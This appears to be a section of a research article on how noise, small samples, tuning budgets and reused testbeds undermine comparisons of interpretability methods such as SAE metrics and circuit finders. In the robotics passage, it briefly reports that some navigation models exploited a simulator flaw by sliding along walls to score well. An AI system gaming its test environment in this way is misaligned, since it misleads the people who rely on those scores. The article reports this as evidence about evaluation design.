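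For other behaviours, the ground truth can come from outside the model. In the hallucination test by Karvonen and colleagues, answers can be checked against established facts. The fault that made Qwen3.5-0.8B repeat its reasoning was tested by editing the weights and checking whether its answers to maths problems improved. An improvement can confirm that the edit helps, but it doesn't prove that the explanation behind the edit is correct.

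These checks also cover only behaviours that someone has thought to measure. A natural model may have many others, so a report that doesn't match the known behaviour may still be correct. For example, even the original OLMo model mentions submarines in about a fifth of its answers to the military prompts. An auditor who reported this would be describing a real behaviour, although nobody put it there on purpose.

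## How benchmark design affects the reliability of a comparison

To show that a gain carries over, researchers need at least four scores, two methods' scores on synthetic models and the same methods' scores on real weights. Each score would change a little if they repeated the evaluation, retrained the method or chose another model. If this variation is as large as the gain, a method can seem to keep or lose its lead by chance.

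Chanin measured the problem for six SAEBench metrics. Sparse probing classifies texts using k latents. SCR and TPP delete N latents and measure the effect on classifiers. RAVEL edits single facts, and automated interpretation scores descriptions of latents. The sixth metric, sae-probes, is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five and a more carefully tuned classifier.

### Noise between repeated runs

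Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The SAE stayed the same, so all the variation came from the metric. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs that are each evaluated once differ reliably (at the 95% level) only if their scores are further apart than

|Δ|* = t · s · √2 ≈ 3.93 s.

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor t, about 2.78, accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five runs.

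| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement score) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The smallest reliable difference in TPP at its standard setting of N = 10 is larger than the score itself. The pattern was similar on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1.

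Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but less than Chanin states. He gives thresholds of about 1.6s for three runs per SAE and 1.0s for five, but his formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s.

These thresholds account only for randomness in the evaluation. A claim about an SAE design also has to account for randomness in training, because two SAEs of the same design differ when they start from different random weights.

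### Whether the metrics can tell SAEs apart

Chanin next trained four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 checkpoints during training. For each metric, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by the typical change in score from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretation. It was below 2 for TPP at N = 10, so a comparison at a single checkpoint would often pick the wrong SAE.

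SCR at N = 10 had a good ratio, at least 3.5, but its score fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs. At N = 500, SCR and TPP scores fell for all four SAEs. Chanin considers this a clear sign of a faulty metric, because an SAE should improve as it trains. The falling scores are a reason to suspect the metrics but don't prove them faulty, because an SAE's latents need not improve when its reconstruction does, as the Matching Pursuit results on synthetic data showed.

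A harder test used four versions of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, each trained from three random seeds. Of 34 scores, only seven had more than 20% of their variance explained by the version, a share that pure noise would exceed less than once in 1,000 tries. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two forms of sae-probes. On nine scores, each seed had a different winner. Chanin notes that picking winners at random would give three different ones 38% of the time, but a researcher who had trained each version once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed. The four versions may also be about equally good, in which case a sound metric shouldn't separate them.

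Noise this large can hide transfer as well as create a false appearance of it. For sae-probes with one latent, the version explained about 27% of the variance. Even a testbed score that exactly matched the noise-free values of that metric would have a correlation of only about √0.27, or 0.52, with single measurements on the real model. A weak correlation between testbed and real scores can therefore come from measurement noise, even if the methods behave the same way in both settings.

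### Checking the metrics against known features

A stable metric can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether two features are firing together. He could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL this way, because automated interpretation requires features with meanings that a language model can describe, and RAVEL requires a language model whose answers can change.

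The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the two ground-truth scores, MCC and F1. MCC measures whether latents point in the right directions, and F1 measures whether they fire at the right times. A correlation of 1 means the metric and the score rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order.

| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
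| Sparse probing, single features, k = 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best, although Chanin's standard is lenient because he accepts a metric that tracks either ground-truth score. SCR looks acceptable at N = 10, but a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six metrics.

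That recommendation needs a caveat, because sae-probes and sparse probing scores depend only on when latents fire. On a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin shuffled the latents' output directions, so that each latent fired at the usual times but wrote the wrong direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the automated interpretation score at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing tracks MCC on the synthetic data presumably because good directions and good firing occur together in normally trained SAEs. A new SAE design could have good firing but poor directions and still score well.

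The verdicts also depend on the synthetic data. On three altered versions of the dataset, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10. Chanin argues that variation between tasks can't explain such a wide range. However, each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations from five items vary a lot by chance.

### How much agreement chance can produce

Spearman's rank correlation, the measure in the table above, is

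ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. In the following invented example, five methods change places between a testbed and real weights.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the testbed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on real weights | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the five methods move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five methods, even a correlation this high could arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, eight agree with the testbed at least this well: the identical order, four with one pair of neighbours swapped, and three with two separate pairs swapped. If the real ranking were unrelated to the testbed ranking, the correlation would therefore be 0.8 or more 6.7% of the time. A reader who chose method A because it ranked first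 on the testbed would have chosen the second-best method on the real model.

Two rankings are more likely to agree by chance when they cover fewer methods. With three methods, they match exactly one time in six. With four, chance produces a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher 17% of the time, and −0.8 or lower equally often. In MIB, the correlation between AUROC and average CMD across four circuit-finding methods was −0.8, so the nearly reversed order could easily be due to chance. All four methods were also variants of edge attribution patching. The scores of related methods tend to rise and fall together, so these four provide less evidence than four unrelated methods would.

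### An earlier version of the problem in robotics

Robotics researchers often compare navigation or control programs in simulation, because tests on real robots are slow. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether these comparisons also hold on real robots. They ran nine navigation models in a real room and in a 3D-scanned copy of it, 810 runs in all, and compared the scores using Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line.

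The correlation between success rates in the simulator and on the real robot was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their success on the real robot varied widely. Some had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator that let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stopped. On a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and nine of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the real robot. The top model in the simulator also came first on the real robot, but its lead in the simulator was just 0.01.

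Kadian and colleagues then searched for simulator settings that predicted reality better. They tried 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of simulated motor noise. The best combination, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation for success to 0.844. The original settings also had no motor noise, so the whole change came from turning off sliding. There was a good physical reason to turn it off, but the search used the same nine models, so some of the improvement may still be luck. Zero noise predicted reality best even though real motors are noisy. Kadian's team suspect that their noise model didn't match the real robot.

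Pearson's correlation also has limits as a guide to choosing between methods. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that it is unstable when the real scores are close together, and that it doesn't directly show whether the ranking is right. Spearman's correlation measures ranking, but treats a swap between near-equals like a swap between very different methods. Mean maximum rank violation accounts for the size of the mistake. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it as the average, over all methods, of the largest real-world gap between a method and any other that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it. In the invented example, suppose that A and B differ by 0.01 on real weights, and so do D and E. The mean maximum rank violation is then 4 × 0.01 / 5 = 0.008. If both gaps are 0.15 instead, it rises to 0.12, while Spearman's correlation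 stays at 0.8.

This measure would suit circuit benchmarks because it compares only rankings, so the scores themselves can differ between the testbed and the real model. It still requires a trustworthy score in the real setting. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) could report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 for picking up objects because 752 trials on real robots had shown which attempts succeeded. A circuit's score on a real language model, by contrast, is itself a proxy.

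### Why models are often the unit to resample

Researchers usually compute a score's error bar by resampling prompts, which shows how much the score would change with other prompts on the same model. A claim about transfer concerns other models, so its error bar should reflect how much the score varies between models.

In another invented example, a trained method's lead in accuracy over its baseline is 0.10, −0.04, 0.08, −0.02 and 0.03 on five models, with 1,000 prompts each. The average lead is 0.03. If the researcher pools all 5,000 prompts as if they were independent, the 95% interval might run from about 0.02 to 0.04, which looks convincing. Treating the five models as the sample gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.11. To narrow that interval, the researcher would need more models, because more prompts would hardly change it.

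The same reasoning applies to any choice that a study makes only once. MIB has a single planted model, so it can't show whether a gap of 0.02 in AUROC would recur on another planted model, however many prompts it uses. Sheng and Fu calculated intervals for the overlap between circuits by resampling 16 combinations of task and circuit type. Those intervals describe variation between tasks and circuit types, but not between retrained networks. If a method is trained, its random seed needs resampling too. Prompts are the right unit to resample only when the claim concerns one particular model, as in an audit before release.

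### Testing a score against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability studies that compare many layers, tasks and methods can produce false positives in the same way. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

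*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating a method's result as a statistical estimate and testing it against networks that lack the structure in question, such as copies with random weights. If T is the score on the trained network and B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of the 20 match or beat the trained network, p is 4/21, or 0.19.

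In one test, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. They did far better than guessing in every layer, but not significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Testing on more reviews would only have made the researchers more confident that the accuracy was above chance. By contrast, when probes predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M, the last layers clearly beat copies in which every layer after the embeddings was random.

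To compare two methods, researchers could use the gain itself as T. They would run both methods on every random copy and count how often the gain there is at least as large as on the trained network. This takes little compute for gradient attribution, but a new SAE must be trained for each random copy. The check therefore takes the most compute for trained methods, which also need it most.

More runs don't help if the score can't distinguish between the candidate explanations. *Dead Salmons* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful when B is set to zero, as is the circuit with only B when A is set to zero, and both are equally simple. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 reveals the difference, because the full network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B outputs 0. A benchmark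 that scores circuits by faithfulness alone would rank methods arbitrarily on such a network.

### Tuning budgets, ceilings and reused testbeds

Trained methods usually have more settings than training-free ones, and researchers introducing a new method have an incentive to try many settings. Suppose they try 20 versions of a learned mask that are all equally good, and noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.037 above their true average. If the baseline gets a single run with its default settings, the comparison will overstate the mask's advantage by about 0.037.

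Choosing the settings on some models and scoring the method on others removes this bias, but tuning still requires a target. A testbed supplies the right answers, so researchers can take full advantage of a method's many settings. On real weights, they have to keep the settings from the testbed or tune towards a proxy, as Mondorf's team did with their mask. A trained method's lead may shrink there partly because its settings no longer fit. Too little tuning can also bias a comparison against a method, as may have happened to the mask in Geng's study.

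Ceilings make methods look more alike than they are, which is the opposite of what lucky tuning does. In Chanin's synthetic test with k = 16, sparse probing detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When scores are this close, small random differences decide the ranking. This may be why accuracy correlated less with MCC at k = 16 than at k = 4, where the task is harder. A ceiling also limits how large a gain can be on the testbed, so the gain may seem to grow on real weights, as in the earlier example with four AUROCs.

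Even if each team tunes fairly, scores can become inflated when a whole field keeps using one testbed. Researchers drop ideas that score badly and build on those that score well, so the surviving methods come to suit that testbed. Keeping some test cases private protects against luck with particular cases, but not against quirks that all the cases share. For example, a robot in Kadian's simulator could have slid along the walls even in a room it had never seen. Tan's held-out circuit models had the same limitation, because nearly all of them came from SIIT too. A stronger check would be tuning on networks with circuits planted by one procedure and testing on networks with circuits planted by another.

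### Should researchers try to maximise an InterpBench score?

In *Zach Furman's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Furman argued that interpretability researchers can't adopt the working habits of mainstream machine learning, where researchers can be careless about statistics because public benchmarks quickly expose bad ideas. Interpretability has no such benchmark, so Furman wants its researchers to design their own safeguards. He cited a study that applied standard neuroscience tools to a simple microprocessor and produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works.

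A co-author of InterpBench drew a different lesson from the microprocessor study, which had also recommended testing methods on systems with known ground truth. In his view, researchers would need to solve one problem, building a sufficiently realistic model with a known answer, instead of guarding against every possible source of error. He still thought a better version of InterpBench could let researchers make progress by gradually improving their scores.

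Furman agreed that such models are valuable, but he noted that researchers who train a model realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, and if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training and the algorithm may be unrealistic. He concluded that nobody should simply try to raise an InterpBench score the way language model developers try to raise scores on knowledge tests.

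The very small gradients in InterpBench's models suggest that Gupta and colleagues only partly escaped this dilemma. A team that worked to raise EAP's score on these models might mostly learn to cope with flat gradients. But without a known circuit, nobody would have noticed how much EAP and ACDC differ on these models, or had a clear question to investigate. The two positions therefore differ less than they seem to. InterpBench is useful for finding failures and tracing their causes, and a higher score on it is a reason to test a method elsewhere.

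### What a study should report before claiming transfer

- The scores of both the method and its baseline in both settings, with the chance level, the maximum and the scale used to compare the gains.
- The number of separately trained models in each setting, and an interval based on resampling those models and the method's own training seeds.
- For a claim about rank order, the number of methods and how often chance would produce the same agreement.
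- How many settings the researchers tried for each method, including the baseline, and which models they used to choose them.
- The gain on networks with random weights, measured in the same way.
- For circuits, the type of ablation, the treatment of tied scores and, as Sheng and Fu recommend, which circuit the study reports and how it compares circuits.
- Whether the gain also appears on a testbed built by a different procedure.
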